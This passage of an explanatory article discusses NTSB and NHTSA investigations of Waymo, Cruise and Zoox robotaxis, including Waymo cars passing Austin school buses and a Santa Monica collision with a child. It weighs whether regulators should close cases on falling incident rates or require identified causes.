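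The list also has two open cases, both about Waymo. One concerns Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses in Austin. It began with events like the one on 12 January 2026 on East Oltorf Street, where the Tesla robotaxi had braked for police vehicles seven months earlier.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

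The NTSB has not called the worker's answer the cause. Its preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker answered wrongly. The video may have been unclear, for instance, or the worker may have been in a hurry. The account also doesn't explain why the car requested help, or whether the software could have rejected an answer that conflicted with what its cameras detected. Engineers could replay the event with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car then waits, the pass depended on the wrong answer, but the NTSB would still have to find out why one mistaken answer was enough to let the car pass.

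This fault differed from the one Waymo had recalled its software to fix the month before. In its recall filing, Waymo described cars that drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to that fault, all from before the fix had reached every car. But in early December, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 passes that the Austin school district alone had documented. Some of those passes may have had other causes, or Waymo and the district may have counted differently.

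In the second open case, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a queued car and ran into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo braked before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. The board has video from the school and the Waymo, so it can work out when she became visible and whether the Waymo could have braked earlier or harder.

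The NTSB has not published a probable cause in either case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added another school-bus pass, from 25 March, to the Austin investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Are falling rates enough?

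Cruise and Zoox both argued that their software was safe because the braking was rare. NHTSA didn't accept this as a reason to avoid a recall, but it closed each case because there were fewer braking events. The alternative is to find the cause of every serious event before closing a case, as the NTSB tries to do for the accidents it investigates.

The best argument for relying on rates is that reducing dangerous events protects people on the road, whether or not anyone can explain the events. The law is also about risk, not explanation. If an update cuts unneeded braking from one in 500 passes of a police car to one in 50,000, and the cars still brake when they should, drivers behind them are much safer even if the engineers never learn what the old network was responding to. Tracing every incident would also be impractical. At ten hours each, the 25,900 Tesla incidents would take about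 130 people a full year, and NHTSA's whole defects office has fewer people than that.

Rates also allow a comparison with human drivers, which a cause can't provide. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in the Austin district. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos. Regulators might protect children at bus stops better by dealing with the human drivers.

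A rate is reliable only if the events are counted reliably. Complaints rise with news coverage, and a company may not be able to find all its own events, as NHTSA suspected in the Tesla visibility case. An older audit, summarised by National Law Review, criticised NHTSA for not consistently working out what manufacturers' early-warning data would look like if there were no defect. Without that baseline, the agency couldn't tell a real change from random variation. Changes in driving conditions can also affect the count. Waymo reported no school-bus citations between March and November 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

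Another weakness of the comparison with human drivers is that their violations are mostly separate mistakes, whereas a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. That is an argument for acting on a fault even when the overall violation rate is low.

The case for requiring causes to be identified is strongest when one count combines incidents with different causes. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 school buses in a month, 15 because the software classifies the vehicle as blocking the bus and five because remote workers give wrong answers. A software fix that prevents the 15 cuts the rate by 75%. A regulator that looked only at the rate might close the case with the remote workers' errors still uncorrected. If the fleet then grew fourfold, those errors would bring the monthly total back to 20.

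NHTSA needs some idea of the cause even to rank hazards. It counts incidents together only if they appear to share a fault, meaning a similar part, a similar failure and similar conditions. Investigators can't tell whether braking near a shadow on a highway and braking near a police car in a parking lot belong in the same count until they know something about why the software brakes.

A single event can also be serious enough to need action before there is any rate to measure. In June 2026 an empty Zoox drove into smoke at a fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the company found no other event like it, but it investigated the root cause and recalled all 105 vehicles within four weeks. (It, too, left the form's entry for the cause blank.)

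However, finding a cause takes time, and cars keep driving while investigators look. By the time the NTSB publishes a report on the Austin school buses, Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times. The cause they identify can also be wrong or incomplete. Waymo named a precise mechanism in its school-bus recall and fixed it, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified came afterwards. This risk is greater with learned software, because engineers under pressure to supply a cause may settle for a plausible one they haven't tested.

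NHTSA seems to have partly accepted the argument for investigating causes. Its inquiry into Waymo's school-bus fix, which covers 2,895 vehicles, will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Regulators could use rates for the many mild cases and ask for a tested cause whenever somebody is hurt. In the Cruise and Zoox investigations, that would have meant explaining seven crashes and examining a random sample of the other events. Nobody outside Cruise can tell from the published count how many of its 7,632 hard brakings were unneeded. If investigators had checked a random sample of 100 and found 20 unneeded, they could have estimated that between about 900 and 2,100 of the total were unneeded.
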